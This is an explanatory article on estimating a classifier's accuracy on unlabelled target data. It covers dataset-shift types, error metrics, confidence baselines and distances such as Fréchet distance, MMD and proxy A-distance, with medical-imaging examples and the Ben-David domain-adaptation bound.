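# Predicting a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled data from dataset distances and meta-regression

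## What does it mean to predict accuracy without labels?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. For example, it might sort chest X-rays into those that show pneumonia and those that do not. Its accuracy is the share of inputs it sorts correctly, which is usually measured by comparing its answers with labels, the correct answers that people have supplied. Predicting accuracy without labels means estimating that share on new data that nobody has labelled. One family of methods measures the distance between the new data and the classifier's training data, then converts that distance into a predicted accuracy.

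Such a prediction would be useful in medicine because a classifier can do worse at hospitals it wasn't trained on. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on X-rays pooled from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center, then tested it on X-rays from a third institution, the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.931 on unseen X-rays from the first two institutions but 0.815 on those from Indiana. Such drops are common. Hahlbohm, Starke and colleagues (2026), in *External validation of a top-ranked model from the RSNA pulmonary embolism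 detection*, cite a review in which 81% of algorithms did worse on outside data and nearly a quarter lost 0.1 AUC or more.

Zech and colleagues could measure the fall because curators in Indiana had read the radiology reports and labelled the images by hand. A hospital that wants to install the program may have no such labels. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, describe a local hospital with its own scanning protocol and no expert annotations. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes current monitoring of radiology software as resource-intensive and often dependent on labels.

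Such a hospital still has the classifier, some labelled data from the training distribution (the source set) and its own unlabelled scans (the target set). Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, define the task as finding a function that maps the classifier and the target set to an estimated accuracy between 0 and 1. Much of the information used for this estimate comes from inside the classifier. A neural network turns each input into a vector of numbers at each layer, and the vector in the last layer before the output holds the input's features. A dataset thus becomes a cloud of points, and a dataset distance is a single number, computed without target labels, that measures how much the source and target distributions differ.

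Accuracy is a crude measure when one class is rare, as Li and colleagues point out. Only 1.0% of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so a classifier that labelled every X-ray "no pneumonia" would have been 99% accurate on them. Most work on dataset distances still predicts plain accuracy.

### Kinds of shift

Let $x$ be an input, $y$ its label, and $P_S$ and $P_T$ the source and target distributions. In *To Annotate or Not?*, a study of text classifiers, Elsahar and Gallé (2019) distinguish three ways the two distributions can differ.

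Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes ($P_S(x) \neq P_T(x)$), but the correct label for any given input stays the same ($P_S(y \mid x) = P_T(y \mid x)$). The standard medical example is a new scanner. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) produce this shift by varying the share of chest X-rays that come from each of two machines.

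Under label shift, the class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same: $P_S(y) \neq P_T(y)$ but $P_S(x \mid y) = P_T(x \mid y)$. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) gives the example of a pneumonia predictor trained in August and then used during an outbreak. The disease causes the same cough as before, but more people have it, so a cough is stronger evidence of pneumonia than it was in training.

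Concept shift is a change in the correct labels while the distribution of inputs stays the same, so $P_S(y \mid x) \neq P_T(y \mid x)$ but $P_S(x) = P_T(x)$. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a patchy, "ground-glass" pattern on chest X-rays, which doctors would have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and might label COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. Because the input distribution is unchanged, no method that uses only the inputs can detect this shift. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) restricts the problem to covariate shift with an unchanged list of classes.

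Data from different institutions can fit several definitions of dataset shift at once. In the data of Zech and colleagues, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, against 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health. The Mount Sinai patients were also about 16 years older on average. The labels at these two sites came from different text-processing programs, while those in Indiana came from human curators.

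Shifts also differ in where they come from. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, define natural shifts as those caused by how the data were collected, and synthetic shifts as those that a program can induce by altering existing images. Their source set is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Sketches of the same kinds of object are a natural shift from it, and ImageNet photographs with added blur, noise or fog are a synthetic one. Because an altered photograph keeps the label of the original, researchers can easily make any number of synthetic shifts and measure a classifier's accuracy on each. The shift that a hospital faces, however, is natural.

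### One model on many datasets, or many models on one

*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two tasks in evaluation without labels. Accuracy estimation predicts one classifier's accuracy on many datasets. For example, a hospital group that owns one program may want to know in which of its clinics the program will work. Model ranking orders many classifiers by their accuracy on one dataset, which would help a clinic with one archive of scans choose between several products.

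In the invented numbers below, the distance works perfectly for accuracy estimation but fails completely at model ranking. Each of the last three columns covers one model and gives the distance from the source set, computed with that model's features, followed by the model's true accuracy.

| Model | Source accuracy | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 10 → 85% | 20 → 75% | 30 → 65% |
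| B | 90% | 5 → 80% | 10 → 70% | 15 → 60% |
| C | 85% | 2 → 75% | 4 → 65% | 6 → 55% |

Along each row, accuracy falls steadily with distance, by 1 point per unit for model A, 2 points for B and 5 for C, so anyone who knows a model's slope can predict its accuracy on all three datasets exactly. But distance ranks the models in reverse order within each column, where model C always has the smallest distance and the lowest accuracy. This happens because each network's feature space has its own scale, so a distance of 10 in one network is not comparable with a distance of 10 in another. Source accuracy ranks the three models correctly on every dataset, but it is a single fixed number for each model, so it cannot distinguish easy datasets from hard ones.

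Using a separate line for each model would correct the ranking in this example, because the predicted accuracies would be exact. Real predictions have errors. An error of 3 points is small if a model's accuracy ranges from 40% to 90% across datasets, but it is enough to misorder candidates whose accuracies are all within 2 points of one another.

### Scoring a predictor

Let $a_j$ be the true accuracy on the $j$-th of $n$ datasets and $\hat a_j$ the predicted one. Two common scores measure the size of the error, the mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE):

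$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} |\hat a_j - a_j|, \qquad \mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (\hat a_j - a_j)^2}.$$

MAE is the average miss in points of accuracy. RMSE gives large misses more weight. For example, misses of 2, 2, 2 and 14 points give an MAE of 5 and an RMSE of 7.2. Elsahar and Gallé also report the largest single miss, which arguably matters most to a hospital with only one decision to make.

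A correlation measures how consistently predicted and true accuracies rise together, not how large the prediction errors are. Pearson's correlation is the covariance of the predicted and true values divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it equals 1 when the points lie on any rising straight line. Spearman's correlation is Pearson's applied to ranks, so it equals 1 whenever the order is right. Suppose the true accuracies on four datasets are 50, 60, 70 and 80%, and the predictions are 70, 80, 90 and 100%. Both correlations are 1, yet every prediction is 20 points too high. A hospital that relied on the first prediction would install a classifier expecting it to err on 30% of cases, when it errs on 50%.

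This problem also occurs in practice. Guillory and colleagues tested distances based on how well a second classifier can separate source images from target images. On natural shifts, these distances had the second-highest correlations with the real drops in accuracy but gave the worst predictions of them. A correlation measures how closely the data follow their best-fitting line, which can be found only when the true accuracies are known. The predictions had to use a line fitted to synthetic shifts, which did not fit the natural ones.

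Different correlation measures can also give very different values for the same results. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) compares the changes in performance on simulated chest X-rays with the changes on real ones, and reports a Pearson correlation of 0.93 but a Kendall correlation of 0.49. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so about a quarter of the pairs were in the wrong order. This is probably because a few large changes between scanners dominate the Pearson correlation, while many small changes between demographic groups lower the Kendall correlation.

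### Baselines

A low error means little unless it is compared with the error of a simple baseline, and four such baselines recur in the literature.

The simplest prediction is that accuracy on the new data will equal accuracy on the source data. Across the twelve networks that Guillory and colleagues tested, this prediction was off by an average of 23 percentage points on natural shifts and 33 on synthetic ones.

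A second guess is the mean drop, the average loss of accuracy over other datasets that have labels. In the experiments of Elsahar and Gallé, it missed by 5.2 points on average for classifying reviews as positive or negative, but by only 1.06 points for tagging words with their parts of speech. An MAE of 1 point would therefore be impressive on the first task but barely better than the mean on the second. The mean can be hard to beat even when a shift is easy to detect. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, and a test on the network's features raised an alarm in 97% of cases. But neither of their two feature-based signals predicted the damage to the classifier's probability estimates better than the mean did.

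The other two baselines use the classifier's confidence. For each input $x$ a classifier gives every class $k$ a probability $p_k(x)$ and answers with the most probable class. Average confidence (AC) is the mean of that highest probability over a dataset $D$:

$$\mathrm{AC}(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \max_k p_k(x).$$

If the probabilities were honest, in the sense that answers with 80% confidence were right 80% of the time, AC on the target set would equal the accuracy there. Modern networks tend to be overconfident, and AC is usually too optimistic. The difference of confidences (DoC) is the usual remedy:

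$$\mathrm{DoC} = \mathrm{AC}(S) - \mathrm{AC}(T), \qquad \hat a_T = a_S - \mathrm{DoC} = \mathrm{AC}(T) - \big(\mathrm{AC}(S) - a_S\big).$$

As the last expression shows, the correction subtracts the overconfidence measured on the source set from the average confidence on the target. For example, suppose a classifier has 85% accuracy and 92% average confidence on the source set, and 80% average confidence on the target. AC predicts 80% accuracy on the target. DoC is 12 points, so its prediction is 85% − 12 points = 73%. The DoC prediction is correct if the classifier is also overconfident by 7 points on the target. If the shift has raised its overconfidence to 15 points, the true accuracy is 65% and the DoC prediction is still 8 points too high.

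Elsahar and Gallé defined this quantity as CONF two years before Guillory and colleagues named it DoC. Guillory and colleagues also used it as the input to a regression, which reduced error on natural shifts by almost half compared with AC. Deng and colleagues found that DoC tracked the accuracy of single models across datasets well, but ranked 45 models on Camelyon17, a set of tumour slides, almost at random, with a Spearman correlation of 0.046.

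### The common recipe

Distance-based methods differ in the distance they use and in the data they fit, but the procedure is nearly always the same.

1. Measure the distance $d_i$ between the source set and each of several labelled datasets, the fitting shifts. Their labels also give the drop in accuracy on each, $\Delta_i = a_S - a_i$.
2. Fit a regression from distance to drop, in the simplest case the straight line $\Delta = w_0 + w_1 d$ with the smallest squared error.
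3. Measure the distance $d_T$ between the source set and the unlabelled target set, and predict $\hat a_T = a_S - (w_0 + w_1 d_T)$.

If a classifier has 90% accuracy on the source set and loses 4, 8 and 12 points on fitting shifts at distances 5, 10 and 15, the line through these drops has slope 0.8 and passes through zero. For a target at distance 12.5, the line predicts a drop of 10 points, and so an accuracy of 80%. This prediction assumes that the target lies close to the same line as the fitting shifts, which is not guaranteed.

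Elsahar and Gallé took the shifts used for fitting from existing labelled collections, such as reviews of different kinds of product. Deng and Zheng made theirs by altering labelled images, and predicted accuracy itself instead of the drop in accuracy. They treated a whole dataset the way ordinary training treats a single image, with the classifier's accuracy on the dataset as its label. Each dataset is called a sample set, a collection of them is a meta-dataset, and fitting a function from descriptions of datasets to accuracy is meta-regression.

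## How is the distance between two datasets measured?

The method predicts accuracy from the distance between the source and target datasets, so the choice of distance determines which differences between them can affect the prediction. Three common distances in accuracy prediction are the Fréchet distance (FD), the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and the proxy A-distance (PAD). FD and MMD compare the two datasets' features directly, while PAD measures how well a second classifier can tell the features of one dataset from those of the other. For text, researchers also use distances between word frequencies.

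### Fréchet distance

FD reduces each cloud of features to a mean and a covariance matrix. The mean $\mu$ is the vector of average feature values. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has the variance of each feature on its diagonal. Its other entries are the covariances between pairs of features, which measure how strongly the two rise and fall together. For a source set $S$ and a target set $T$,

$$\mathrm{FD}(S,T) = \|\mu_S - \mu_T\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_S + \Sigma_T - 2(\Sigma_S\Sigma_T)^{1/2}\big).$$

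The first term is the squared distance between the two means. In the second, $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries), and the power of ½ is a matrix square root, which gives $\Sigma_S\Sigma_T$ when multiplied by itself.

With a single feature, the trace term is $\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_T^2 - 2\sigma_S\sigma_T$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. This is a perfect square, so

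$$\mathrm{FD} = (\mu_S-\mu_T)^2 + (\sigma_S-\sigma_T)^2.$$

If the source has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and the target has mean 1 and standard deviation 2, the differences in mean and standard deviation each contribute 1, so FD is 2.

With several features, FD also depends on how they vary together. Suppose two features each have mean 0 and variance 1 in both datasets, but are uncorrelated in the source and have a correlation of 0.8 in the target. FD is then about 0.42, all of it due to the difference in correlation.

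The formula comes from the problem of turning one normal (Gaussian) distribution into another while keeping the average squared distance moved as small as possible. In the one-feature example, the best way is to move each source value $x$ to $1+2x$. This moves the value by $1+x$, and the average of $(1+x)^2$ over the source is 2, the same as FD. This minimum average is called the squared 2-Wasserstein distance. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that FD equals the squared 2-Wasserstein distance exactly when both distributions are Gaussian. For other distributions, FD is the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the two Gaussians that have the same means and covariances.

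FD is therefore zero whenever two datasets have the same mean and covariance, however else they differ. For example, a dataset in which half the values are −1 and half are 1 has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its FD from a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation is zero, although the two have very different shapes. Real features are not Gaussian either. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) points out that the features of Inception, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, are never negative and that about 2% of them are exactly zero.

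FD became popular for judging image generators. In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) computed FD between the Inception features of real and generated images, and named the score the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). To check it, they damaged photographs of faces with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, and the score rose steadily with the amount of damage. These alterations resemble the synthetic shifts used in accuracy prediction. Deng and Zheng kept the formula but replaced Inception's features with those of the classifier whose accuracy they wanted to predict.

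A change in the features raises the Fréchet distance (FD) whether or not it causes the classifier to make mistakes. Deng and Zheng found a large FD between their training photographs and the Caltech photographs, which have plain backgrounds, but their classifier was right on 93.4% of the Caltech images.

### Bias in small samples

The true means and covariances are unknown, so people use the sample values instead. This makes FD too large on average. Suppose both samples come from the same distribution, so the true FD is zero. The two sample means will still differ slightly by chance, and because FD squares the differences, they add up instead of cancelling. If there are $m$ features with variance 1 and $n$ images in each sample, the first term alone averages $2m/n$. For 2,048 features (the number in Inception's last layer before the output) and 1,000 images, that is about 4.1.

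The covariances are a bigger problem, because a covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries to estimate. Chen and colleagues prove that for Gaussian features the bias can grow in proportion to $m^2/n$, where $m$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of images. Doubling the number of features can then require four times as many images to keep the bias the same.

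The error in an estimated distance can be far larger than the true distance. In a simulation with 5,000 features and a true distance of 5, Chen and colleagues drew 100,000 samples and obtained an average estimate of 37.9. The estimates had a standard deviation of only 0.014 over 50 repetitions, so repeating the measurement would not have revealed the problem. The same kind of error occurs with real images. For seven image generators, the average error in FID was 3.59 with 10,000 images and 0.63 with 50,000. The training and test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, should be almost zero apart, but Bińkowski and colleagues obtained an FID of about 8.1 between them with 10,000 images.

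A small sample can inflate the Fréchet distance (FD), which distorts the prediction when the target set is smaller than the datasets used for fitting. If the regression line predicts a loss of 0.8 points of accuracy per unit of FD, and the target set's small size inflates its FD by 5, the predicted drop is 4 points too large. One precaution is to compute every distance from the same number of examples.

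Equal sample sizes do not remove the problem entirely, because the bias also depends on the distributions. In *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, Chong and Forsyth (2019) trained two image generators with identical architectures and found that which one had the better FID depended on the number of images used to compute it. In accuracy prediction, the bias could likewise differ between a blurred dataset used for fitting and a natural target dataset of the same size. Some evidence suggests that this is tolerable. When Deng and Zheng varied the size of their sample sets, the errors of a linear regression on FD stayed fairly stable.

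Chong and Forsyth also proposed a correction. They found that FID rises almost linearly with $1/n$, so they computed it at several sample sizes, fitted a line and read off its value at $1/n = 0$, which corresponds to an infinite sample. Chen and colleagues describe the simplest version, which doubles the FD from two thirds of the data and subtracts the FD from the remaining third. For example, if the true distance is 5 and the bias is $3{,}000/n$, samples of 2,000 and 1,000 images give 6.5 and 8, and the corrected distance is $2 \times 6.5 - 8 = 5$.

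The straight-line correction works only if the bias is close to linear in $1/n$. In the simulation with 5,000 features, it gave −9.1, which is impossible for a squared distance, while a new estimator by Chen and colleagues gave 4.9. But the new estimator doesn't help with small samples. On the image generators, its average error with 10,000 images was 102, far worse than that of the uncorrected formula.

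### Maximum mean discrepancy

MMD compares only means, but it can first add new coordinates to each feature vector. If $\phi$ is the function that produces the longer vector, and the source and target sets contain $n_S$ examples $s_i$ and $n_T$ examples $t_j$, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}(S,T) = \Big\| \frac{1}{n_S}\sum_{i}\phi(s_i) - \frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{j}\phi(t_j) \Big\|.$$

The simplest choice is $\phi(x) = x$. MMD is then the distance between the mean feature vectors, so it misses any change in spread. Suppose the source set contains −1 and 1 and the target set contains −2 and 2. Both means are 0, so MMD is 0, while FD is 1 because the standard deviation rises from 1 to 2. If $\phi$ also includes the square of each value, so that $\phi(x) = (x, x^2)$, the mean vectors become (0, 1) and (0, 4), and MMD is 3.

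In practice nobody needs to write out the long vectors. A kernel is a function $k(x,y)$ that gives the dot product of $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(y)$ directly, and acts as a score for how similar $x$ and $y$ are. Expanding the square of the formula above gives

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(s,s')} + \overline{k(t,t')} - 2\,\overline{k(s,t)},$$

where each bar is an average over pairs of examples. MMD is therefore large when examples resemble others in their own dataset more than they resemble examples in the other one.

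The case $\phi(x) = x$ corresponds to the linear kernel, $k(x,y) = x \cdot y$. A common alternative is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,y) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

which is 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Here $\sigma$ is a width that the user chooses. With $\sigma = 1$, the averages for the two small datasets above are 0.57 within the source, 0.50 within the target and 0.31 between them, so the squared MMD is about 0.45. With this kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Bińkowski and colleagues used a cubic kernel instead, which compares the mean, the variance and the skewness (how lopsided a distribution is).

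A distance that can in principle detect every difference between two datasets may still give an uninformative number. If the Gaussian kernel's width $\sigma$ is very small, even close neighbours score almost 0, and if it is very large, all pairs score almost 1. Bińkowski and colleagues warn that the kernel's rapid decay causes problems when there are many features.

The choice of kernel can matter as much as the choice of distance. In *Domain Divergences*, Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020) correlated 12 distances with how much performance a text model loses on a new kind of text. For recognising names, MMD's correlation was 0.50 with a rational quadratic kernel and 0.22 with a Gaussian kernel, which decays faster. For tagging parts of speech, the Gaussian kernel gave the higher correlation, 0.40 against 0.25. A report that MMD works or fails therefore means little unless it names the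 kernel. Guillory and colleagues computed MMD as the distance between mean feature vectors, so their results are evidence only about the linear version.

MMD has a clear advantage over FD because its square has a simple unbiased estimator, which leaves out the pairs that match an example with itself when averaging within each dataset. With the cubic kernel, this estimate was essentially zero between the CIFAR-10 training and test images with only 2,000 images. However, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of examples, so Bińkowski and colleagues recommend averaging the estimate over several small subsets.

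### Proxy A-distance

PAD turns the comparison into a classification problem. If a program can easily tell which dataset an example came from, the datasets are far apart. The steps are:

1. Take equal numbers of source and target examples and label each with its origin.
2. Set some of them aside, and train a domain classifier on the rest to predict the origin.
3. Measure its error $\varepsilon$ on the examples set aside.
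4. Compute $\mathrm{PAD} = 2(1 - 2\varepsilon)$.

An error of 0.5 is no better than guessing and gives a PAD of 0. An error of 0.2 gives 1.2, and an error of 0 gives the maximum of 2. Two papers, by Elsahar and Gallé and by Kashyap and colleagues, leave out the factor of 2 and use $1 - 2\varepsilon$, so the same errors give 0, 0.6 and 1. The difference matters to anyone who applies a published regression line to their own distances. Within a single study it has no effect, because the regression fits a slope twice as steep.

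Both the equal numbers and the separate test examples are necessary. If 90% of the examples came from the source, a domain classifier that always predicted "source" would have an error of 0.1 and a PAD of 1.6, even if the two datasets were identical. A flexible domain classifier can also memorise its training examples, and measuring its error on them would then make any two datasets look perfectly separable. Guillory and colleagues trained their domain classifier on 40% of the examples, used another 10% to tune the settings and measured the distance on the remaining 50%.

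PAD approximates a quantity called the $\mathcal{H}$-divergence, the basis of the theory that links distance to accuracy. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be a family of possible domain classifiers, and let $h(x) = 1$ mean that classifier $h$ assigns $x$ to the target. Then

$$d_{\mathcal{H}}(S,T) = 2\,\sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \big|P_S[h(x)=1] - P_T[h(x)=1]\big|,$$

where $\sup$ denotes the largest value that any classifier in the family can approach. For example, a domain classifier that assigns 80% of target examples and 20% of source examples to the target has an error of 0.2. The gap between the percentages is 0.6, and doubling it gives 1.2, as before. Finding the best classifier in the family is usually infeasible, so PAD uses one that ordinary training produces.

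The PAD depends on the type of domain classifier. Suppose the source and target are both Gaussian with mean 0, but the source has a standard deviation of 1 and the target 2. A classifier limited to a single cut-off has an error of at least 0.42, so the PAD is at most 0.32. A classifier that can assign every value beyond ±1.36 to the target has an error of 0.34, for a PAD of 0.65. Similarly, with many features, a linear domain classifier separates datasets with different means much better than datasets that differ only in spread.

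### Saturation and PAD*

PAD reaches its maximum of 2 when the domain classifier makes no mistakes. If three hospitals each printed their name in the corner of every X-ray, a domain classifier could separate each hospital's images from the source images by reading the corner. All three hospitals would then have a PAD of 2, even if one used the same scanner as the source and another used a very different one.

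Elsahar and Gallé tested this problem on product reviews by adding one tag to the start of every source review and another to the start of every target review. The tags show which dataset a review came from but are unrelated to whether it is positive. PAD reached its maximum for every pair of domains. When all the distances are equal, a regression can only predict the average drop, so PAD's predictions were off by 4.35 points on average, the same as the mean-drop baseline. Predictions from the difference of confidences (DoC), which uses no domain classifier, were off by 2.88 points.

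Elsahar and Gallé proposed a variant, PAD*, to deal with differences that are irrelevant to the task. For example, the "To:" line of a message can reveal which collection the message came from without helping a program find the names in it. They train the task classifier, then freeze it and train the domain classifier on its last-layer features instead of on the text. The idea is that a network trained for a task should discard information the task does not need.

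On the tagged reviews, PAD* did no better than PAD, with an average error of 4.6 points. This appears to depend on the depth of the task classifier. In two-layer networks, the tag was still detectable in the features, and PAD* stayed close to its maximum. In five-layer networks, PAD* again varied between pairs of domains, probably because the higher layers had discarded the tag. PAD* therefore excludes irrelevant differences only to the extent that the network has removed them from its features. Guillory and colleagues also trained their domain classifiers on features, so their distance, the A-proxy, resembles PAD* more than PAD.

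### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance treats each dataset as a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by the distance it travels:

$$W(S,T) = \inf_{\gamma} \sum_{x,y} \|x-y\|\,\gamma(x,y).$$

Here $\gamma(x,y)$ is the amount moved from $x$ to $y$, and $\inf$ is the least total over all plans that turn the source into the target. With one feature and datasets of equal size, the best plan sorts both datasets and matches their values in order. Turning the values −1 and 1 into −2 and 2 moves each value by 1, so the distance is 1.

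This version averages the distance travelled, whereas the 2-Wasserstein distance behind FD uses its square. More importantly, it uses the examples themselves rather than their means and covariances, so it also responds to differences in shape. Finding the best plan takes a lot of computation when there are many features and examples. Kashyap and colleagues computed the distance on random samples of 1,000 sentences and averaged three runs.

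The table compares the four distances on simple cases with one feature. The source is always a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The values are exact, with no sampling error, and PAD uses the best single cut-off.

| Target | FD | MMD (linear) | PAD | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, mean 1, deviation 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.77 | 1 |
| Gaussian, mean 0, deviation 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
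| Half −1, half 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Gaussian, mean 10, deviation 1 | 100 | 10 | 2.00 | 10 |
| Gaussian, mean 20, deviation 1 | 400 | 20 | 2.00 | 20 |

The last two rows also show that the distances grow at different rates. When the shift in the mean doubles, FD quadruples, the linear MMD and the Wasserstein distance double, and PAD does not change. If accuracy fell by the same amount for each unit of shift, a straight line would fit accuracy against the linear MMD perfectly, but not accuracy against FD.

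### Distances between word frequencies

For text, one can instead compare how often each word occurs in the two datasets, which takes less computation and needs no neural network. Kashyap and colleagues first removed very common words such as "the", then kept the 10,000 most frequent of the rest.

Let $P(w)$ and $Q(w)$ be the shares of word $w$ in the two datasets. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

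$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_w P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}.$$

Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, with shares of 50% and 50% in $P$ and 75% and 25% in $Q$. With natural logarithms, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ is 0.144 but $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is 0.131, so the result depends on which dataset comes first. A worse problem is that $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ becomes infinite if any word occurs in $P$ but never in $Q$.

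The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids both problems by comparing each dataset with their average, $M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M).$$

In the example it is 0.034 in either order. Like PAD, it saturates, reaching its maximum of $\log 2$ (about 0.69) when the datasets have no words in common.

The Rényi divergence adds an adjustable parameter $\alpha$:

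$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_w P(w)^{\alpha}\,Q(w)^{1-\alpha}.$$

The Rényi divergence approaches the KL divergence as $\alpha$ approaches 1. Kashyap and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.99, which gives nearly the same values as KL in ordinary cases. Unlike KL, the Rényi divergence stays finite for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 as long as the datasets share at least one word.

None of the three distances depends on word order. "Not bad, good" and "not good, bad" contain the same words, so the distance between them is zero, although one is praise and the other a complaint. The distances also do not depend on the classifier, so they are the same for a model that handles new vocabulary well and for one that does not.

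### Choices that change the number

Two people can apply the same formula to the same pair of datasets and get very different distances. One reason is that they may compare either raw inputs or features. Bińkowski and colleagues note that distances between pixels capture little of what natural images show. Work on images therefore nearly always uses features, but these depend on how software prepares the images. *Clean FID*, a study described in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021), found that common software libraries shrink images in different ways, and that such details can change FID greatly. If a hospital resizes its scans with different software from that used on the source set, part of the measured distance may come from the software. That part is spurious if the hospital resizes the scans only to measure the distance, but not entirely spurious if the classifier will receive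 the same resized scans in use.

The distance also depends on which network and layer the features come from. Chen and colleagues computed FD with features from three networks, using 50,000 images for each. The average error of the uncorrected formula was 0.63 with Inception, 6.94 with DINOv2 and 0.23 with CLIP. Some of this variation comes from the scale of the features. If every feature were 10 times larger, FD would be 100 times larger and the linear MMD 10 times larger. PAD would barely change, because the domain classifier could have weights 10 times smaller. Earlier layers generally keep more detail that is irrelevant to the task, so a change of background or printed text can affect the distance more there than in the last layer.

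A small sample inflates FD, as explained above, but tends to lower PAD, because a domain classifier with few training examples makes more mistakes on new ones. Kashyap and colleagues therefore recommend PAD only when there are enough examples to train the domain classifier. With a small target set, a regression on FD could predict too low an accuracy, and one on PAD could predict too high an accuracy.

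Finally, a distance can be large just because the target lacks some of the source's classes. Suppose half the source images are cats, all with a feature value of 0, and half are dogs, all with a value of 10. The source has mean 5 and deviation 5. A target with only cats has mean 0 and deviation 0, so FD is 25 + 25 = 50, even though the cats look the same in both sets. Removing the dogs from the source set reduces FD to 0. Guillory and colleagues did this for target sets that contain only some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and they measured source accuracy on the same classes. Deng and Zheng kept only 12 classes that their test collections shared.

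This remedy requires knowing which classes occur in the target, but not the label of each image. It cannot correct for a change in how common the classes are. A target with 90% cats and 10% dogs has mean 1 and deviation 3, so FD is 16 + 4 = 20. No class is missing and the animals look the same as before, so the classifier's accuracy on cats and its accuracy on dogs are unchanged.

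## Why should distance be related to accuracy, and when is it not?

A classifier learns from the source set, so we would expect it to make more mistakes on data that look less like the source. Theory supports this expectation with an upper bound on the target error that grows with the distance between the source and target distributions. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved the first version in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006) and gave the refined version below in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010).

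### The bound

Let $h$ be the classifier, and let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ be its error rates (1 minus accuracy) on the source and target distributions. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the family of classifiers that $h$ belongs to, such as all those with a straight-line boundary. For a task with two classes,

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda.$$

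The first term is the source error, which anyone can estimate from labelled source data. The second is half of a divergence that measures how much the rate of disagreement between two classifiers can change from source to target:

$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) = 2\sup_{h,h' \in \mathcal{H}} \big|P_S[h(x)\neq h'(x)] - P_T[h(x)\neq h'(x)]\big|.$$

For example, if two classifiers in the family disagree on 5% of source inputs and 35% of target inputs, half the divergence is at least 0.30. Calculating the divergence requires no labels.

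The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest total error that any single classifier in the family achieves on the two distributions:

$$\lambda = \min_{h' \in \mathcal{H}} \big[\varepsilon_S(h') + \varepsilon_T(h')\big].$$

Let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves it. If even $h^*$ does badly, no classifier in the family does well on both distributions, so one that does well on the source can't be expected to do well on the target.

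The proof has three steps:

1. Wherever $h$ is wrong on the target, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree. So $\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_T(h^*) + P_T[h \neq h^*]$.
2. By the definition of the divergence, the two classifiers' rate of disagreement on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$.
3. Where they disagree on the source, at least one of them is wrong. So $P_S[h \neq h^*] \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$.

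Putting the steps together gives the bound, with the two errors of $h^*$ adding up to $\lambda$.

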